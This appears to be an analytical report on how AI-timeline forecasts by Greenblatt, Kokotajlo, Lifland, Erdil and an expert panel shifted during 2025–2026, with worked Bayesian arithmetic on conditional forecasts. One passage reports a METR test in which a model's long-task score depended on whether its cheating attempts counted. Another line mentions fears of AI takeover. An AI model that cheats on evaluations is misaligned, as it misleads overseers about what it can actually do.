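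Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds. If Christiano gave gold an 8% chance overall, then by Bayes' rule he must have given it about a 13% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and about 6% if it wouldn't. Gold was very unlikely either way, so even such a big surprise only doubled the odds. By the averaging rule, no gold by 2025 should have lowered his figure for 2040 by only about one point, to 24%.

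Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and said he would revise by less if it won gold without doing so. In 2025, AI won gold, but no AI solved the sixth and hardest problem.

Few forecasters say in advance how a result for one year would change their probability for another. Christiano did so in his note on Olympiad gold. Without it, people could now easily claim that the gold proves AGI is close, or that it is irrelevant because the Olympiad is a school contest.

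### Bold predictions that failed

The collection by jessicata gives almost the opposite impression, because most of its predictions about 2025 were too optimistic about AI. One person forecast a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, but the best model got about 37%. Another thought the AI agent Manus needed only six more months of improvement to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure".

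As jessicata points out, people who expect nothing remarkable to happen next year rarely post about it, so a collection of notable short-term predictions will contain too many from optimists. The AI Digest asked all its respondents the same questions, and their median forecast was too low on five of the seven measures in the table above and too high on the other two. jessicata's collection also includes an underestimate of her own. She had predicted that AI would still fail a certain word puzzle or a close variant of it, and marked that prediction false because reasoning models had improved more than she expected.

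The failures are also weak evidence against short timelines, because most people with short timelines never expected the predicted events. Suppose people with short timelines gave a 3% chance to AI replacing half of white-collar jobs within six months, and people with long timelines gave it 0.5%. The failure then favours long timelines by 99.5 to 97, or a factor of 1.03, which would barely change a forecast for any year.

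A more serious forecast of the same kind is about to expire. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Someone who had given this milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2026, 50% by 2030 and 80% by 2040 would lower the last two figures to 44% and 78% if the year ended without it. Cotra expected the year to end without it, so that result would give her no reason for a larger change.

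### The time horizon forecasts for 2026

The clearest diagnostic test before 2026 came from *AI 2027*. One of its curves assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. In August 2025 the LessWrong user tdko noted that this curve reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while OpenAI's new GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. A steady doubling every seven months would have given about 45 minutes by the end of the year.

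The two predictions were far enough apart for the result to distinguish between them, and the steady trend came much closer. Even by April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was only an hour and a half. This was strong evidence against the predicted accelerating curve, and therefore against arrival in 2027. It was much weaker evidence against accelerating growth in general, because the acceleration could start later, and it was almost no evidence about 2040.

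Forecasters then underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, on the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the panel expected for the rest of the year had already happened.

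*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 50% time horizon was about five and a half times the 80% time horizon for GPT-5, and about eight times for the leading models of early 2026. If the ratio is still in that range, the 80% time horizon is now between three and a half and five hours, so LEAP's median forecasts for the end of the year were probably about right or a little low.

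The experts and the superforecasters gave nearly the same number, so that outcome can't show which group understands AI better. They disagreed about when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median expert expected it by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings. Someone who held both of the experts' median forecasts would expect those doublings to take three or four years, even though the measured figure had just doubled during a three-week survey. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. A panellist who accepts that projection should raise their probability of eight hours by 2030 to near certainty, but has less reason to change their probability for 2040, which was probably already high.

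Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 show how confusing a single measurement can be. In January she predicted a 24-hour time horizon. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In March Cotra decided that 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100. The November figure is 27 hours. It comes from a different set of tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but for now her January forecast looks better than her March one.

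The measurements themselves are open to dispute. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts at cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success. Those figures are at least four and a half doublings apart, or well over a year of progress at the current pace.

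Growth rates are more reliable than levels. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. (One possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, stronger people attempting the harder tasks, might affect the doubling time too.)

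An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace, which hardly matters to a forecast for 2040. The pace of doubling matters more. By the arithmetic in METR's 2025 paper, the time horizon would reach one month in late 2029. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one month around September 2027. If that pace lasts, any milestone that depends mainly on long software tasks becomes more likely by 2030.

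### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the failed predictions in jessicata's collection was a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. LEAP's experts were more cautious, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved using AI in November 2026.

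If the chance were the same every year from 2026 to 2040, LEAP's 60% would mean about 6% a year. The panel was right that a solution would probably come, but it came much sooner than most of them would have guessed. The bolder forecaster missed by eleven months. Anyone who took the failure in 2025 as evidence against a solution by 2030 would have moved that forecast the wrong way.

Cotra was also too cautious here. In January she listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal.

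The proof should raise the probability of AGI a lot for someone who thought that original mathematics was beyond current methods. It should do so for distant dates as well as near ones, because it removes a reason for thinking that AI might never reach AGI. But some people with modest expectations of AI had already allowed for such a proof. One prediction in jessicata's collection was that AI would dominate pure mathematics within five years without speeding up technology, because most modern pure mathematics has no practical use. On that view, the proof is no evidence of faster progress elsewhere. A sceptic who thinks that AI will struggle wherever answers are hard to check can also accept the proof without changing their forecast much, because computers can check proofs.

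### Work that is hard to check

Results on work that needs judgement are now better evidence of whether timelines are short or long. People with short timelines mostly expect skill at checkable tasks to carry over to research, management and other work of this kind, while people with long timelines mostly doubt it. METR has begun to test this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures may not last.

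Forecasters also disagree about how long a time horizon AI needs for long projects. Cotra suggests that most software projects that take many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks. If AI agents could divide up the work and keep good records, a time horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for projects of almost any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. If it did work, people who think AGI needs a time horizon of many years would have to move their forecasts much earlier. At the present pace, AI should reach 80 hours in 2027, so evidence could settle this disagreement soon.

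Data from inside the AI companies may be more useful still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of 80% time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improves as fast as benchmark performance, it will trail the benchmarks by about 18 months at the current pace. That would be a large correction to a forecast for 2028 and a small one for 2040. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company could easily mislead. But if the difference in pace persists, the gap will keep growing, and forecasts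 for the 2030s will also have to move later.

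## How published forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters who change their minds publish one new date or one new probability, so readers can't tell which years gained probability and which lost it. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, published probabilities for two target years in August 2025, alongside the ones he had held at the start of that year.

### Greenblatt's August 2025 revision

Greenblatt was forecasting full automation of AI research and development, which he has since described as the point at which firing all the humans would slow the work by only about 5%. The first two rows below come from his post for Redwood Research, and the rest are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

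| Arrival | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.53 |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | 0.82 |
| From 2029 through 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.29 |
| From 2029 through 2032, if not before | 33% | 35% | 1.09 |
| After 2032 or never | 50% | 55% | 1.22 |

Greenblatt moved ten percentage points of probability for full automation out of the years before 2029. Five went to 2029 through 2032, and the other five went to later dates or never. He described his timelines as "somewhat longer", which is true, but he had also become more confident that full automation would come in those four years.

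Very little of this was due to time passing. If he had given full automation a 3% chance of arriving in the first eight months of 2025, its not arriving by then would have cut the figure for 2029 only from 25% to about 23%.

The main cause of the shift was that AI progress did not leap ahead in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might give AI a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was less than a third of that. He now expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by around August 2029. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he gave about a 25% chance.

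Even then, AI would not have automated the research. Greenblatt allowed about two more years for research engineering and between three months and a year and a half for everything else. Adding the midpoint of each estimate to August 2029 gives the middle of 2032. That is more than three years after the start of 2029 and a few months before the start of 2033, which roughly fits the 15% and 45% he gave for those dates. He thought most scenarios with full automation before 2028 now needed a breakthrough.

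One reason to raise the 2033 figure was that another year of growth made it less likely that AI had nearly stopped improving after GPT-4. Greenblatt didn't say how much weight he gave this argument, but we can guess from his numbers. If the year's news had only made early arrival less likely, the probabilities of all other outcomes would have risen proportionally, from a total of 75% to 85%, and the chance of arrival by the start of 2033 would have been 43% instead of the 45% he gave. The argument may account for the extra two points, though he was probably also rounding to the nearest five.

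Someone who had never expected a leap in 2025 could reasonably have moved their forecast earlier on the same facts. They would have had no probability on early dates to give up, and would mainly have noticed that time horizons were doubling about 50% faster than their historical rate.

A reader of the post asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt was relying on the whole year's trend as well as GPT-5, but the next few models showed that the reader had a point. Another reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Redwood Research's post, thought GPT-5's unimpressive performance had brought AGI closer, because rival companies would see that they could still catch up and would spend more.

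### The reversal in April 2026

Eight months later Redwood Research published Greenblatt's new figure for the same date, which had nearly doubled to a little under 30%.

The two figures describe slightly different milestones. The 30% was for what Greenblatt calls AI R&D parity, the point at which the leading company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research and development than to go back to using the AI of 2020. People could still be contributing a good deal then. For full automation he gave "perhaps 26%". Going from 15% to 26% multiplies the odds by 2.0, whereas going from 15% to 30% would multiply them by 2.4, so comparing the two headline numbers overstates the change.

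The 26% is also almost the same as the 25% he had given at the start of 2025, but much less time was left.

| Forecast made | Full automation by the end of 2028 | Time left | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | 4 years | 7% |
| August 2025 | 15% | 3.4 years | 5% |
| April 2026 | 26% | 2.7 years | 10% |

By the last column, Greenblatt was considerably more bullish in April 2026 than before the disappointments of 2025.

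Several things changed his mind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were better than he expected. He would have attributed that to ordinary variation if Opus 4.6 had not beaten his expectations again. He had also thought AI would improve more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to improve faster, partly because companies were about to use much more computing power for training.

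Greenblatt was more surprised by progress on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check. An AI can write a set of tests for such a task, try something, see which tests fail and try again until its budget runs out. Bad decisions waste time but seldom ruin the project. Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, provided they didn't need new ideas. He now thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100.

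He tried this himself on two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, almost unaided. On a hard problem in AI research, where others had already found most of the easy improvements, it made as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at choosing which ideas to pursue and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

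That contrast is probably why the figure rose only to 26%. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement, and Greenblatt thought that judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out tasks. The easy-to-check results still mattered to his forecast for 2028 because they gave him a real example of time horizons growing faster than exponentially, and because they could let AI take over enough of the engineering to speed up the rest of the research.

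The change in the later date is less clear. Greenblatt's median for parity was early 2031. In August 2025 his median for full automation had been sometime after the start of 2033, but parity is the easier milestone, so part of the difference comes from the definitions. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of the post, lists his chances of parity as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. With his median, these figures imply that if parity hasn't already arrived, the chance of it arriving is about 13% in 2027 and 14% a year from 2028 until early 2031. Greenblatt expected the growth of computing power to begin slowing within about three years, but his yearly chances up to 2031 don't show the drop that Todd and Patel predicted.

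He also warned that his numbers were unstable, and had moved them later during the previous week just by thinking more. In comments on an AI Futures Project update, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his figures and decided he was close to Lifland. Little can be inferred from a change of two or three points.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has reconstructed a much longer record of two members' forecasts. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

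| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
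| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries in the table are rough. Kokotajlo did not state a median in 2018. He gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and Lifland guessed that this "maybe means something like 2070". In early 2020 Kokotajlo raised the 30% to 40%, which Lifland converted to a median of 2050. A ten-point rise in the probability for 2040, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6, therefore appears in the table as a median twenty years earlier. When a forecaster spreads probability thinly over many decades, modest evidence can move the median a long way.

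The November 2020 entry records a different forecast, a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. Kokotajlo may well have shortened his AGI forecast by about twenty years in 2020, but the table is not enough to establish this.

Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and the spring of 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 6%. One mistake could easily have caused the whole run, and some of his reasons suggest that one did. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety tend to believe in them already. In July 2022 he decided he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and raised his probability for 2036 or earlier from a little over 10% to about 20%. In the middle of 2024 he moved his median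 from 2038 to 2035, which he now attributes at least partly to spending a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. If he had known in 2021 that the people he was discounting would later persuade him, he could have moved some of the way then.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later in 2025. Kokotajlo did so first, in February, and credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected that he found it convincing because pretraining had seemed to slow down. In July, Lifland pushed his forecast back two years after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In August, Kokotajlo announced a median of around the end of 2029 after "a good conversation" with Greenblatt about timelines, and recommended Greenblatt's post.

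These forecasters read each other's work and use the same METR data, so when three of them lengthen their timelines in one summer, it is much weaker evidence than if three independent forecasters had done so.

### Automated Coder in 2026

Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project described the two shifts as similar. They are similar in months, but Kokotajlo's was larger as a share of the time remaining. The time until his median date fell by about 40%, from a little under four years to a little over two, while Lifland's fell by about 30%, from about six years to a little over four.

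Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time and lower required time horizon, described earlier, account for nearly all of his shift. The shorter doubling time reduces the wait from 3.9 years to about 2.8, and the lower required time horizon removes another six months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. This calculation is crude because both men expect growth to speed up. Lifland mostly changed his doubling time, which he reduced to 4.5 months, and kept the same required time horizon.

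The group also had some lesser reasons. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would automate its own development sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. The group gave these predictions a little weight, using the averaging rule from earlier in this report. If nobody at the companies had expected Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do expect it must count slightly in favour.

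In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had hardly changed, although Kokotajlo's median had moved seven months earlier, to November 2027, and Lifland's had moved six months earlier, to January 2030. Their method had changed more. To depend less on time horizons, they added forecasts based on revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

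The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at Automated Coder at 20:

number of doublings = log₂ (19 / 1) = 4.25

time needed = 4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The weakest input is probably the current uplift, which is assumed to be 2. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add 2.3 doublings, or almost a year.

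All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for Automated Coder, which made the group somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

### What the medians conceal

The August update also included dates for 10% and 90%, which most forecasters leave out.

| Automated Coder | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
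| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10% dates are five months apart, their medians about two years and their 90% dates forty years. The two expect different things after 2030, but a reader who saw only the medians would think Lifland was just slightly more cautious than Kokotajlo.

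Between his 10% date and his median, Lifland gives Automated Coder about a 20% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't already arrived. Between his median and his 90% date, that chance averages about 4%. Kokotajlo's is about 50% a year in both periods. Lifland's forecast therefore has the large drop around 2030 expected from the argument about computing power. Kokotajlo's has no such drop, presumably because he expects AI to have automated the research before the chips and money run short.

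Suppose each man's median date passes with no Automated Coder and no other news. Kokotajlo's median would move about a year later, from November 2027 to late 2028. If Lifland's 4% applied evenly to every year after January 2030, his median would jump to 2047. His yearly chance more likely falls gradually, which would make the jump smaller. It would still be many times larger than Kokotajlo's, and far larger than the 2025 shift in the group's timelines that newspapers reported.

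Wiblin's one-year shortening, mentioned earlier, has the same limitation. It describes how the middle of his forecast moved, but the probability he gives for 2036 might have changed a lot or hardly at all.

### November 2026

The largest revisions in this period followed a report that METR published in November on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help.)

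Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

This was a large change for Lifland. His August dates imply roughly a 20% chance of Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and his chance for a superhuman researcher should have been lower still, because that is harder to build. Going from 20% to just over 50% multiplies the odds by about four, so the evidence from those three months would need a Bayes factor of at least four to justify the change.

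One of the group's methods applies Bayes' rule by elimination. Their model generates many possible futures with different assumptions about how AI research works. They discarded every future in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date of the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May.

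This procedure is sensible if the model is right. But when fewer than one future in 25 remains, those left are unusual, and it becomes quite likely that the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research. The group accepted that its model had been wrong in some way but could not settle on the reason. Its simpler methods, which extend recent trends in measures such as the share of Anthropic's work that AI does, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Those are probably the better guide for now.

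The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely agreed with METR in an explainer but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI might automate AI research soon, but they doubt that this would quickly produce AI that beats experts at everything else, because other fields need data that an AI company can't generate itself. For them, METR's report should greatly raise the odds of a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 and raise the odds of superintelligence by then much less.

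Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If so, part of the acceleration will fade when companies can no longer add chips so quickly, and forecasts for the 2030s should move less than forecasts for 2027.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the group's revision but put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that many people were only making changes they should have made months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was going, and Mowshowitz asks what anyone had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Such late changes are the predictable kind of revision that Carlsmith warned about. The complaint is fair when applied to anyone who expected METR to confirm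 what the companies were saying. It is less fair to the AI Futures Project, whose model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability. The group made an error about AI, but it did not ignore a revision it could see coming.

Others revised their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, whose note about Olympiad gold concerned transformative AI by 2040, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause. Much of this was a response to a single report, so the number of people who revised their forecasts adds little evidence. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, many of the new forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

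### Erdil's 20%

In late November Kokotajlo went on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Ege Erdil, whose median for AI that can do all remote work had been 2045. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert.

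The odds differ by at least a factor of four, as much as Lifland's whole revision after the METR report, though the two men agreed that the difference was not huge. Both numbers are high enough that a government ought to have a plan.

If we treat Erdil's two milestones as one, his figures imply a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. If 2028 ended without an intelligence explosion and the 4% annual chance continued, his median would move to the end of 2045, almost exactly where it was in 2025. His view of the 2030s and 2040s may therefore have hardly changed, and the five-year shift in his median may come entirely from a larger chance that AI takes off in the next two years.

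## Conditional forecasts and linked milestones

When Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. Other forecasts assume that the milestone will arrive eventually, that an easier milestone has already arrived, or that some piece of evidence has appeared. People call all of these forecasts conditional, and a reader who overlooks the condition can misread the date by several years.

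### If the milestone arrives at all

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It also asked when this would happen, if it did. AGI here meant a commercially available system that could beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

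The median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These three figures apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the overall chances, multiply each by 80%:

by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The institute's summary gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is easy to misread as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. That median is conditional, and the condition was given an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

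These products are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 30% and 70% chance, in the same order, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' individual forecasts imply a 30%, 24% and 67% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 30%. Multiplying each person's answers before taking the median avoids the problem.

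A conditional median can also stay the same when the overall forecast changes. Suppose new evidence raises the experts' estimated chance of AGI before 2100 from 80% to 90% without changing the conditional dates. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 rises from 20% to 22.5%, and the chance by 2065 rises from 60% to 67.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and 1.4 respectively. The conditional median is still 2050, so readers who follow only that figure will miss the revision.

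### If nobody slows AI down

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues chose to forecast progress "as fast as is technically feasible" because they thought this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. The choice makes their new dates harder to compare with their old ones. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved seven months earlier between April and August. If his April figure allowed for a slowdown, some of that shift came from the new assumption rather than from news about AI.

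Changing an assumption usually affects forecasts for distant dates most. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will slow AI down from the start of 2028.

| Target year | Chance with no slowdown | Chance with a slowdown | Overall chance | Odds factor if the forecaster starts assuming no slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 50% | 30% | 44% | 1.3 |
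| 2035 | 75% | 40% | 65% | 1.7 |

If this forecaster switches from reporting the overall chance to reporting the chance with no slowdown, the 2035 figure rises by ten points. The increase looks like a revision caused by good news about the 2030s, even though the forecaster has no new evidence.

The exact wording of a condition also matters. Read literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" might exclude a stock-market crash that cut off the AI companies' funding, but the November forecast assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and a crash isn't deliberate. In the same article, Lifland and colleagues urged the AI companies to pause. If the companies do, the forecast for 2027 will be void, neither a success nor a failure. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, said that his forecasts "(mostly? probably?)" ignored aggressive government action but allowed for ordinary regulation,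 and that this might be a mistake. He at least stated his assumptions, which are probably about as vague as most forecasters'.

### If an earlier milestone has arrived

Greenblatt's median for AI R&D parity, described in the previous section, was early 2031. His median for AI that beats the top human experts at nearly everything was about three and a half years later. He also estimated the wait between the two directly, assuming that parity comes before 2035. His median for that wait was only about 1.75 years, about half the gap between the two medians.

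These figures are consistent. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 12 years, and the gap between it and the second is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6 years, however long the first one took. The table gives the total wait for the second milestone in each of the nine equally likely cases.

| | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone after 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
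| First milestone after 4 years | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| First milestone after 12 years | 13 | 14 | 18 |

The median wait for the first milestone is 4 years and the median total wait for the second is 8, but the median gap between them is only 2 years. The second milestone comes late if either part of the wait is long, and at least one part is long in five of the nine cases. Subtracting the first median from the second therefore overstates the median gap. Adding the median gap to the first median gives 6 years, which understates the median total wait, because the second milestone has only a 44% chance of arriving by then.

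In reality the two waits are probably linked. If AI research turns out to be easier than expected, both milestones should come sooner. Greenblatt wrote that if parity arrived in mid-2028, he would expect a shorter gap after it. We can add such a link to the example by changing which gaps go with which arrival dates:

- if the first milestone takes 2 years, the gap is 1, 1 or 2 years
- if it takes 4 years, the gap is 1, 2 or 6 years
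- if it takes 12 years, the gap is 2, 6 or 6 years

Each length of gap is still as common as before, so the average gap is still 3 years. But if the first milestone arrives after only 2 years, the average gap is now 1.3 years. The second milestone is then expected earlier, both because the gap starts sooner and because it is shorter on average.

The link also changes the comparison of medians. The nine totals are now 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 18, with a median of 6. That is two years more than the median wait for the first milestone, the same as the median gap, because long waits now tend to go with long gaps. So if Greenblatt thinks the link is strong, skewed waits can't explain all of the difference between his 3.5 and 1.75 years, and some of it must come from the condition he attached. The 3.5 years covers every case, while the 1.75 years leaves out those in which parity comes after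 2035, which tend to have the longest gaps. In the linked example, the median gap is 2 years overall, but 1.5 years if the first milestone arrives within four years.

A forecast of the gap between two milestones should include the starting date the forecaster assumed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how quickly stronger AI would follow a superhuman coder that arrived in March 2027. Someone who expects that coder in 2033 shouldn't just add six years to all the forecast's later dates.

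Detailed scenarios have a similar problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that a scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will usually move too fast. Each step may be the most likely one, but a step can run late by much more than it can run early. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an independent 60% chance of happening as quickly as written, the chance that all ten do is 0.6%.

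Evidence can change the expected date of the first milestone, the gap between it and the next, or both. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these effects for METR's November finding that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson moved a lot towards expecting AI research to be automated soon, and more moderately towards expecting progress to then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. AI had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without experiments running short of computing power. That rules out the strictest view, that extra research labour hardly helps unless computing power speeds up as well, but a shortage could still slow progress later.

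Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and, if it is, a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2030. The probability of reaching superintelligence by this route is then 16%. If METR's finding raises the first figure to 60% and the second to 50%, that probability rises to 30%. A forecaster who forgets to revise the second figure will get 24% instead. For a 2045 target, the time between automation and superintelligence would matter much less, since even a slow transition would probably be complete by then.

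### Updates stated in advance

A forecaster can also say beforehand how evidence would change their forecast, as Christiano did for Olympiad gold. For example, they might say, "I give full automation of AI research a 40% chance by 2030. If AI can do month-long research projects by the end of 2027, I will raise that to 60%, and if it can't, I will lower it to 20%." By the averaging rule from earlier, this forecaster must think AI has a 50% chance of reaching the 2027 milestone.

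Stating both branches makes the result harder to explain away and gives other people something to check before the final date. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had added others that would resolve sooner.

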